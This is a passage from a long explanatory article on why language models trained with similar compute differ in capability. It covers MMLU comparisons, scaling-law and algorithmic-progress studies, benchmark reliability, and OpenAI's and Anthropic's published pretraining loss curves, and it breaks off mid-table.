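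Phi-3-mini is an extreme case because its score was measured after post-training and larger models generated some of its training text. Excluding it still leaves an eightfold difference in training compute between PaLM 540B and Qwen2.5-3B.

The formula also fails to predict the gap between GPT-3 and Qwen3-1.7B. It predicts a lower loss for GPT-3 (2.01) than for the much smaller Qwen model (2.14), yet the Qwen model scored 19 points higher with 17% more compute. Its advantage must come from factors the formula leaves out or from the test itself.

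### Pairs that differ in fewer ways

Some pairs of models share enough to give a rough size for each cause.

| Comparison | Main difference | Change in compute | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher to Chinchilla | Split between parameters and tokens | +17% | +7.6 points |
| Chinchilla to Llama 65B | Text | −7% | −4.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B to Qwen2.5-7B | Text and training recipe | +5% | +7.6 points |
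| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-30B-A3B | Architecture | −25% | +8.4 points |
| Llama 65B before and after instruction tuning | Post-training | Very small | +5.5 points |

The way DeepMind split compute between model size and training data probably explains only part of the 7.6-point gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, since DeepMind also improved its training recipe. Google's results with PaLM 62B do support the idea that models of this period needed more text. A version trained for longer scored 62.8%, against 55.1% for the original, though it also used more compute.

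Llama 65B and Chinchilla have almost the same size, token count and compute, so neither total compute nor its division between model size and training tokens can explain much of the gap between them. Touvron and colleagues suggest that Llama was trained on too few books and academic papers. Its training data included 177 gigabytes of these, while they say Chinchilla, Gopher and PaLM were trained on up to two terabytes of books. They think the larger quantity of books may also explain why Gopher clearly beat GPT-3 on MMLU but not on other tests.

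Llama 65B scored higher than Chinchilla on many other tests. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it scored 72.6% with five examples, against Chinchilla's 64.1%. It also led on all five common-sense tests for which both have scores. The text of the Llama paper lists BoolQ as an exception, but its table has Llama ahead, 85.3% to 83.7%. So even when two models match in compute and in how it is split between model size and training data, which one scores higher can depend on the test. Llama's 4-point deficit on MMLU doesn't mean that its training text was worse in general.

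Alibaba tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both overtrained dense models, in the same way. Qwen led by 8 points on MMLU but by 29 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scored 49.8% to Llama 3's 20.5%. This uneven lead suggests that the difference came more from Qwen's training text, which probably included a larger share of mathematics, than from a generally better training method.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) compared the two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open imitation of Llama, as a test of data quality. The second version's MMLU scores began to rise above chance earlier than the first version's, as the researchers had predicted from fine-tuning weaker models.

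The Qwen3 models are useful for comparing architectures because Alibaba trained them on the same 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, beat the dense Qwen3-4B with a quarter less compute. On MMLU, it also matched Qwen3-14B, a dense model that scored 81.1% and took 4.7 times as much compute. The mixture-of-experts design therefore has a compute multiplier of nearly five on this test. The multiplier would be somewhat lower on MATH, where Qwen3-14B led by three points. The design doesn't save memory, since all 30 billion parameters have to be stored.

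### Post-training and teachers

Post-training is hard to compare across the table because most of the scores are for models that had none, while the Phi scores include it. Its effect on MMLU varies a lot. In *OPT-IML*, instruction tuning on nearly 2,000 tasks raised OPT-175B from 34.2% to 47.1%. Google's instruction tuning raised PaLM 540B only from 71.3% to 73.5%. Llama 65B's gain was between these two, enough to put it above Chinchilla with almost no additional compute.

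Newer post-training methods can add more, even to a strong model. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test, Qwen3-4B scored 72.8% after pretraining. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 77.3% for the post-trained model when it answers directly and 83.7% when it reasons at length first, though the second score depends partly on compute spent while answering. If Phi-4's post-training added between 4 and 11 points, which seems possible given these two scores, its score after pretraining would have been within the range of the larger Qwen models in the table instead of above them.

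The gain from post-training also depends on the pretraining before it. *How2Everything* (2026) took versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from different points in pretraining and gave each the same post-training. On a test of writing practical instructions, reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the score of a model that had completed 10% of its pretraining and 20.3 points to the score of one that had completed all of it. Points gained in one pair of models therefore can't simply be added to points gained in another.

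Distillation is the hardest cause to isolate, because no two models in the table differ only in whether they were trained on another model's outputs. Alibaba post-trained its small Qwen3 models on the outputs of its large ones, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* says this worked better than the full post-training process and took a tenth of the chip time. The scores in the table were measured before post-training, so this doesn't affect them. But the base models also learned from other models' outputs, because Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3's pretraining. If the 72-billion-parameter version wrote them, each trillion tokens took 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a sixth of the compute used to train Qwen3-4B.

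### How far to trust the scores

One model can get very different MMLU scores depending on the testing program. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs in common use: the original, Stanford's and one from the research group EleutherAI. Analytics India Magazine reports that Llama 65B scored 63.7% with the original and 48.8% with EleutherAI's, and that the ranking of models also changed. That 15-point difference is larger than any in the table of pairs. Some programs compare the probabilities a model gives to the answers, while others have it write the letter of its choice, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

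GPT-3 and OPT-175B have the same size, about the same compute and similar settings, but comparing them on MMLU is nearly useless because GPT-3's reported scores differ so much. The usual figure is 43.9%, but *OPT-IML* lists 32.3%, so OPT-175B either trails GPT-3 by ten points or leads it by two. On tests that gave the models no examples, Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. Reported MMLU scores for other models vary less. PaLM 540B is listed at 69.3% and 71.3%, and Llama 3 8B at 66.2% and 66.6%.

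Testing every model the same way removes most of the effect of different test methods. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) did this for the leading models of its time, with the same five examples per subject and the same prompts for all but Claude. Alibaba also used a single method to test the Llama 3 and Qwen models discussed here. Four of these models were trained with between 6.5 × 10²³ and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and their scores range from 66.6% to 81.4%. So at least 14.8 points of the spread are not a result of different testing.

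Newer models may also have trained on more questions of this kind. MMLU has been public since 2020, and Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports signs of contamination in some newer models. Training on text in the format of a test can also raise scores, as it did for phi-1 on HumanEval. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 47.5%, above GPT-3, with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Google's Gemma-3-1B is twice as large as the Qwen model and scored 26.3%, barely above guessing. The Qwen model probably beat GPT-3 because its training text suited the test, not because it is more capable in general. When Hugging Face replaced MMLU and five other tests with harder ones in 2024, some models moved by as many as 59 places in the ranking, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

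The test is also insensitive at both ends. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores stayed near 25%, the result of guessing, until pretraining loss fell below about 2.2. Two models with slightly different losses can therefore score very differently if they are on either side of that threshold, while two weaker models score about the same. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) found that standard MMLU mostly failed to distinguish between models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters during their first 180 billion training tokens, while a modified version ranked them by size throughout.

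Multiple-choice scoring is part of the cause. A model may give the right answer a steadily higher probability as compute grows, but it earns the point only when that probability is higher than that of every wrong option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that each step in converting raw probabilities to right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation between MMLU scores and pretraining compute.

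MMLU leaves little room to distinguish the strongest models. Human experts average 89.8%, and several models were within five points of that by 2025. Qwen2.5-72B and the largest Qwen3 model look almost equal on MMLU, with scores of 86.1% and 87.8%, but they scored 58.1% and 68.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor that usually offers ten answers instead of four.

### The same models on harder tests

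Six of the models with similar compute have scores on MMLU-Pro, MATH and the graduate-level science test GPQA. All the scores come from Alibaba's tests of the models before post-training.

| Model | 6ND, in FLOP | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | 62.6% | 36.8% | 28.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.2 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6% | 35.4% | 25.8% | 20.5% |
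| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 73.0% | 50.6% | 36.9% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 × 10²³ | 74.2% | 45.0% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5 × 10²³ | 81.4% | 61.5% | 43.9% | 59.0% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B came first on every test, so its lead doesn't depend on MMLU. It beat Llama 3 8B, whose training compute was within about 10% of its own, by 15 points on MMLU, 26 on MMLU-Pro and 39 on MATH. MMLU is easier than the other two tests, so its scores understated much of the difference between the models.

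The order of the others changed. Qwen3-4B overtook Qwen2.5-7B on all three harder tests, though only by half a point on GPQA. Qwen3-1.7B overtook Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3 8B on all three, with about half of Llama's compute. The newer models had more text about science, mathematics and code late in pretraining, which helps on these tests. Alibaba chose the tests and trained five of the six models, so Llama might compare better on tests chosen by someone else. Even so, Llama 3 8B's GPQA score is about the score expected from guessing.

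## Statistical studies of compute and capability across many models

Comparisons of a few released models show that the training recipe can matter a great deal, but not how much it usually matters. Statistical studies estimate this by fitting one formula to the compute, release dates and scores of dozens or hundreds of models. Their results seem to conflict, with compute explaining about a third of the differences between models by one measure and nearly 90% of performance at the frontier by another. Much of the conflict arises because some comparisons cover a wider range of compute than others.

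### Falling compute for the same loss

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published losses on a few standard text collections. Training compute ranged over eight orders of magnitude. They adapted Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula so that both terms shrink with Y, the number of years since a reference date:

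L = (A/N^α) × e^(−pY) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qY)

The formula omits the constant E because the study's data were insufficient to estimate it reliably. A year of progress has the same effect as fixed percentage increases in parameters and tokens. Effective parameters grow at a rate of p/α a year and effective tokens at q/β, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold over that period, while the compute used in training grew about a million-fold. Increased compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in loss between landmark models, and better algorithms accounted for the rest.

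Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that no models in the data show a saving anywhere near 22,000-fold. They also count better training text under "algorithms", because their formula can't separate the effects of a model's design and its data on how much it learns per token. Patel and Han separated the two in controlled runs and found that text accounted for more of the gain.

### Families that convert compute at different rates

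Loss on Wikipedia is a poor guide to coding or mathematics. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses benchmark scores from 77 pretrained models in 21 families, which are sets of models of different sizes that share a recipe, such as Llama 2. A single weighted average of scores on eight benchmarks, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, captured nearly 80% of it, and three such averages captured about 97%. So a model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others.

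Within each family, this general score S rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ log C + ν

The slope θ and the height ν differ from family to family. The line explained over 90% of the variation within each family, though many families have only three to five models, and a line fits so few points easily. The pattern also held for families with unusual training text, such as the multilingual BLOOM and the coding model StarCoder, which makes the result more convincing.

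The relationship between compute and ability differs across model families, so models trained with the same number of FLOPs can differ in ability. Ruan and colleagues therefore express a model's ability as the compute that the Llama 2 recipe would have needed to reach it. To test their approach, they fitted formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted how 30 larger models would perform on tasks such as unscrambling words. Predictions from benchmark scores were far more accurate than predictions from training compute. They also published their formulas before newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B were released, and the formulas predicted those models' results well.

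### One scale for models that took different tests

Long-term comparisons are difficult because benchmarks wear out. GPT-2 would score zero on today's hard mathematics tests, and recent models get nearly everything right on the tests of 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating an ability a for each model and a difficulty d for each benchmark on the same scale:

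score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope s is larger for benchmarks whose questions are about equally hard. If an old and a new model have no benchmark in common, a third model that shares a benchmark with each connects their scores.

The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Every model had at least four scores. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to zero. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60, GPT-4.5's was 2.09 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The ability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit used neither dates nor compute, so it did not build in any relationship with them.

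A single score for overall ability does not capture some specialisation. Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

### How much more efficient recipes become each year

To estimate efficiency gains, Ho, Denain and colleagues related ability to training compute C:

a = k ln C + b

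Here k measures how much extra compute raises ability under a fixed recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The study first estimated k within three model families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and got an average of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of ability. With k fixed, it then calculated b for every model and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

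The estimate is very uncertain because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The yearly saving is 5-fold using Llama's k, 4-fold using Llama 2's, and 20-fold using Llama 3.1's. The confidence intervals widen the range to between 1 and 50, where 1 would mean no progress. The researchers could not explain why extra compute seemed to help Llama 3.1 less. One possible reason is that Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones in post-training, which would raise the small models' scores and flatten the line.

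They left out distilled models for a similar reason. The compute totals exclude the teacher's compute, so including these models would distort the relationship between ability and the compute of the final training run. But developers often don't disclose distillation, and even leading models such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from larger ones. It is also unclear how much synthetic text should disqualify a model. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with distilled models included, and tried several other methods.

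| Method | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three Llama families, no distilled models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Distilled models included, Qwen 2.5 added as a fourth family | 5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| k from all models together | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Direct search for later models with similar ability and less compute | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

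Including distilled models hardly changed the result, so the choice of method matters more than whether they are included. Fitting all the models together gives a low estimate because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so some of the recipes' benefit shows up as an effect of compute. The last method has too few models to be reliable, so its range is wide.

The researchers also measured how ability rose when compute stayed about the same, which is the most direct evidence here on why models with similar compute differ. They started with a frontier model and selected later models whose compute was within a factor of 1.4 of its own. Ability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, depending on the compute level, with a median of about 0.4. At the median rate, a year of progress at equal compute raises ability as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute does for a single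 training recipe.

However, release date is only a rough proxy for recipe quality. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had different recipes at the same time, and treating the difference as a monthly trend would imply a 240-million-fold reduction in training compute over a year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

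Epoch AI applies the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates with new results. The index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in September 2026, with 166. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced in November 2026 that the index had moved to a Bayesian model, so older and newer values may not match exactly. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which the next section covers.

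Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It found a similar acceleration in two other measures, which cover mathematics and the length of tasks models can complete. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration.

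Pretraining compute excludes the heavier reinforcement learning and longer answers that came with reasoning models, so a line fitted to models from before September 2024 would underestimate the capability of later ones. The speed-up is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so it may also cover a narrower range of tasks than the index suggests.

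### Savings that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training transformers with up to 29 million parameters alongside LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the transformer. The reducible loss fell as C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5.

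Most other improvements did not have this effect. Gundlach and colleagues built an older-style transformer by undoing four later changes, including those to its activation function and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was almost the same, at −0.089. They then estimated the total saving for a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which was typical for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Compute saving | Share of total, by logarithm |
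|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan and colleagues' split | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan and colleagues' split to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two changes, whose benefit depends on scale, make up 88% of the total. The move to Chinchilla's split is a distant second, but its saving grows with scale. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the older split takes 1.2 times as much compute as Chinchilla's at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² and about 13 times as much at 5 × 10²³, roughly Gopher's budget. Gopher wasted less than that because DeepMind made it smaller than the older law recommended. The formula uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP falls from a factor of 3.7 to 2.3.

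The transformer's 352-fold saving is much less certain. The largest runs took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of over 60,000. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total saving from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even when the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments also left out changes in training text, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier estimate of 22,000.

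If an algorithm's compute savings grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because each model uses more compute than the last and the transformer's advantage over LSTMs widens with compute. The same models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so they show no progress against that baseline.

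Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines how much scale dependence distorts AI companies' own estimates of the compute saved by better training recipes. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then uses a new recipe to train a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old recipe would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new recipe reduces the compute needed 3.3-fold. If the company instead used the new recipe to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the old recipe needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the reduction would be 2.5-fold. The 2.5-fold figure is the right one for predicting progress when a company can't get more compute.

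Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, since companies probably compare each model with a recent one, and compute grows only a few-fold in between. Gundlach and colleagues' exponents support this. Even the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the most scale-dependent change they measured, grows only about 1.5-fold when compute triples. Over a decade in which compute grows a million-fold, the difference is much larger. A compute multiplier should therefore be reported with the amount of compute at which it was measured.

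### Why compute can explain nearly everything or very little

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 non-reasoning models, released from late 2022 to early 2025, to their compute, developer and release period. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among those from major developers. Yet it accounted for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B.

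Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th to get the same score.

A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that ability depends only on the logarithm of compute plus the efficiency of the recipe, and that the two are unrelated. If efficiency follows a bell curve, a 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles means a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. If compute is spread evenly over w orders of magnitude, its variance is w²/12, and the share of variation it explains is:

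(w²/12) / (w²/12 + 0.63²)

| Largest compute divided by smallest | Share explained by compute |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 88% |

Only the range of compute changes between rows; the benefit of compute and the spread of recipes stay the same. Compute explains little in the first row, as it did for the sixteen models in the previous section, which covered the same threefold range. Over a million-fold range, even a recipe 40 times better than another accounts for only a small part of the total difference.

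Differences in release date widen the spread further. If recipes become six times as efficient each year, a three-year gap is equivalent to using 216 times as much compute. At 2.7 times a year, it is equivalent to about 20 times as much. Both multiples are larger than the whole range of compute in the second row, so among models of similar compute from different years, date and recipe matter more than the FLOP count.

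In the real data, compute explained only 32% of the variation in capability across the 809 models, compared with the roughly 65% that the table suggests, even though the 95th percentile for compute was about 1,300 times the 5th. The 41-fold figure covers only the ten main developers and excludes differences between them. Many of the 809 models are also fine-tuned from shared base models. Mertens and colleagues give every version of a base model the same token count, so compute can't explain differences between those versions.

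Differences between developers can also reflect compute missing from the data. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft's lead presumably comes largely from its Phi models, which learned partly from larger models.

### Guessed compute and selective release

The leading companies rarely publish parameter or token counts, so for GPT-4.5 Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that compiles such figures. They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In their regression, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the score. The score rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and the predicted contribution from compute was 2.9. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the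 estimated compute, that contribution would fall to 2.1, so compute would still be the main cause of the improvement but would not account for all of it. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier.

Selective release is harder to correct for. A model trained on little data may attract attention only if its recipe is unusually good, while one trained on a vast amount can do well with an ordinary recipe. Among published models, extra data therefore seems less useful than it is, and algorithmic progress seems faster. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points to a suspiciously low data exponent of about 0.04 and estimates, as a first pass, that this bias could overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting for it would lengthen a halving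 time of eight months to six years. The correction may be too large, because a formula without E gives lower exponents even without selection and also lowers the estimated yearly gain.

The opposite bias is also possible. Companies with the most compute often also have the best researchers and training text, and all of these have improved together over time. A regression may then credit compute with gains that came from the recipe, as happened when Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted all their models together. Released models alone can't show which bias is stronger. Controlled experiments avoid both biases, but few researchers can afford to run them at the scale of the largest models.

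*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score, rather than the average, that developers have reached at each level of pretraining compute. It presents this estimate as a conservative guide for choosing a compute budget. The estimate reflects only the training recipes in the data, so a model trained with a new or little-used recipe could score higher with the same compute.

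## Developers' internal measurements of loss and capability

The companies that train the leading models know how much compute they used, but outsiders have to estimate it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses but not the compute used, so most comparisons based on these figures match models on loss rather than total compute. These comparisons are still relevant because two models with the same loss predict text about equally well, however their developers split compute between parameters and tokens. If one is much more capable, the likely reasons are its post-training and the compute it uses while answering. Developers also choose how to divide their compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

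### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. It also proposed common limits on loss that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. To support the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models (models that have finished pretraining but have had no post-training). It measured all of them on one fixed set of text that it had taken from its own codebase and kept out of training.

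*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years. GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, and the main exception in between was the larger GPT-4.5, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). In 2026 the loss dropped sharply, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

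If these losses are averages per token in natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37% and GPT-6.2 Astra 47%. They are far below the values of around 2 in the scaling-law studies because code is more predictable than web text. The formulas from those studies therefore can't convert OpenAI's losses into compute.

The flat stretch may be partly due to how loss was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it splits the same code into fewer and longer tokens. Each token is harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is just as good. OpenAI also acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

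### Equal loss and unequal capability

Anthropic replied with its own loss curve two weeks later. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study that recommended very large models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it alone, partly because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

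Kaplan uses both the losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as evidence. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. The figures in the table come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

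| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
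| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scored about 10 points higher than the first. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in score but only 0.002 in loss. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to this training.

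GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. OpenAI had used more compute to pretrain GPT-4.5, but at least on this index, the extra pretraining raised capability less than o3's reinforcement learning and longer answers did. Among Anthropic's recent models, Opus 5.5 similarly had a higher loss than the August internal model but scored slightly better.

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones, so the index may favour Claude in comparisons between the companies, though this matters less for comparisons within a company. Neither company reported how much compute these models used for reinforcement learning, which is a more serious gap in the evidence. The pairs therefore show that post-training can greatly change capability without changing loss, but not how much capability was gained per FLOP. Some of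 the gain also depends on compute used after training, since o1 and o3 write far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this, because it measures how well the base model predicts existing text with no chance to reason first.

An analysis of open models suggests that the pattern is common. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text written after all the models' training data. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula to their scores on Epoch AI's public index:

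index = a − b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress wasn't reflected in lower loss. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, but release date captures every improvement outside pretraining, including longer answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

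Scores rose much faster than 6.9 points a year from GPT-4o to o3. This may be partly because Ivanov included only reasoning models, which leaves out the initial jump from models that answer directly to models that reason first. Ivanov also warns that the leading closed models may follow a different trend.

### The 2026 drop in OpenAI's loss

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, examined the sudden improvement in OpenAI's loss curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten.

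Capability didn't speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break in trend at that point. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss, and slower improvement could hide part of the benefit of a lower loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

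The hypothesis fits the earlier history. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in its index became almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Two years later, loss fell faster without a matching change in capability. Over a year or two, a change in how fast loss falls is therefore a poor guide to how fast capability grows, and vice versa.

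The drop might also be weak evidence of how fast pretraining research is advancing. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. A new base model around March 2026 could then combine two years of ordinary research, and OpenAI could follow it with several increases in scale over the next five or six months. On this account, the loss would have fallen more steadily if OpenAI could have used each improvement as it came. The user doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found.

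Anthropic's curve gives that argument some support, because Anthropic had no pause as long as OpenAI's and its progress sped up much less, or hardly at all. METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. According to figures in 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. From then until November, it fell by about 0.022 a year counting only released models, or 0.043 a year including Anthropic's best internal model, which had a loss of 0.225.

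gw's account predicts that training compute rose in several steps from early 2026. Compute figures would help settle the question, but OpenAI's chart has only dates on its horizontal axis. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training FLOPs on that axis.

### Magic's comparison at known compute

In September 2026, Magic, a company that wants to build coding agents, published a chart of loss against training compute in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. The chart compares Magic's models with the base models of DeepSeek V4 Pro and other open systems. It uses 6ND for training compute and measures loss in bits per byte, which removes the effect of different tokenizers.

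Magic trained four models, each with about ten times the compute of the one before, and fitted a curve to their losses. The multiplier in the table is DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute divided by the compute at which Magic's curve reaches the same loss.

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magic, about 10²³ FLOP | Magic, about 10²⁴ FLOP | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
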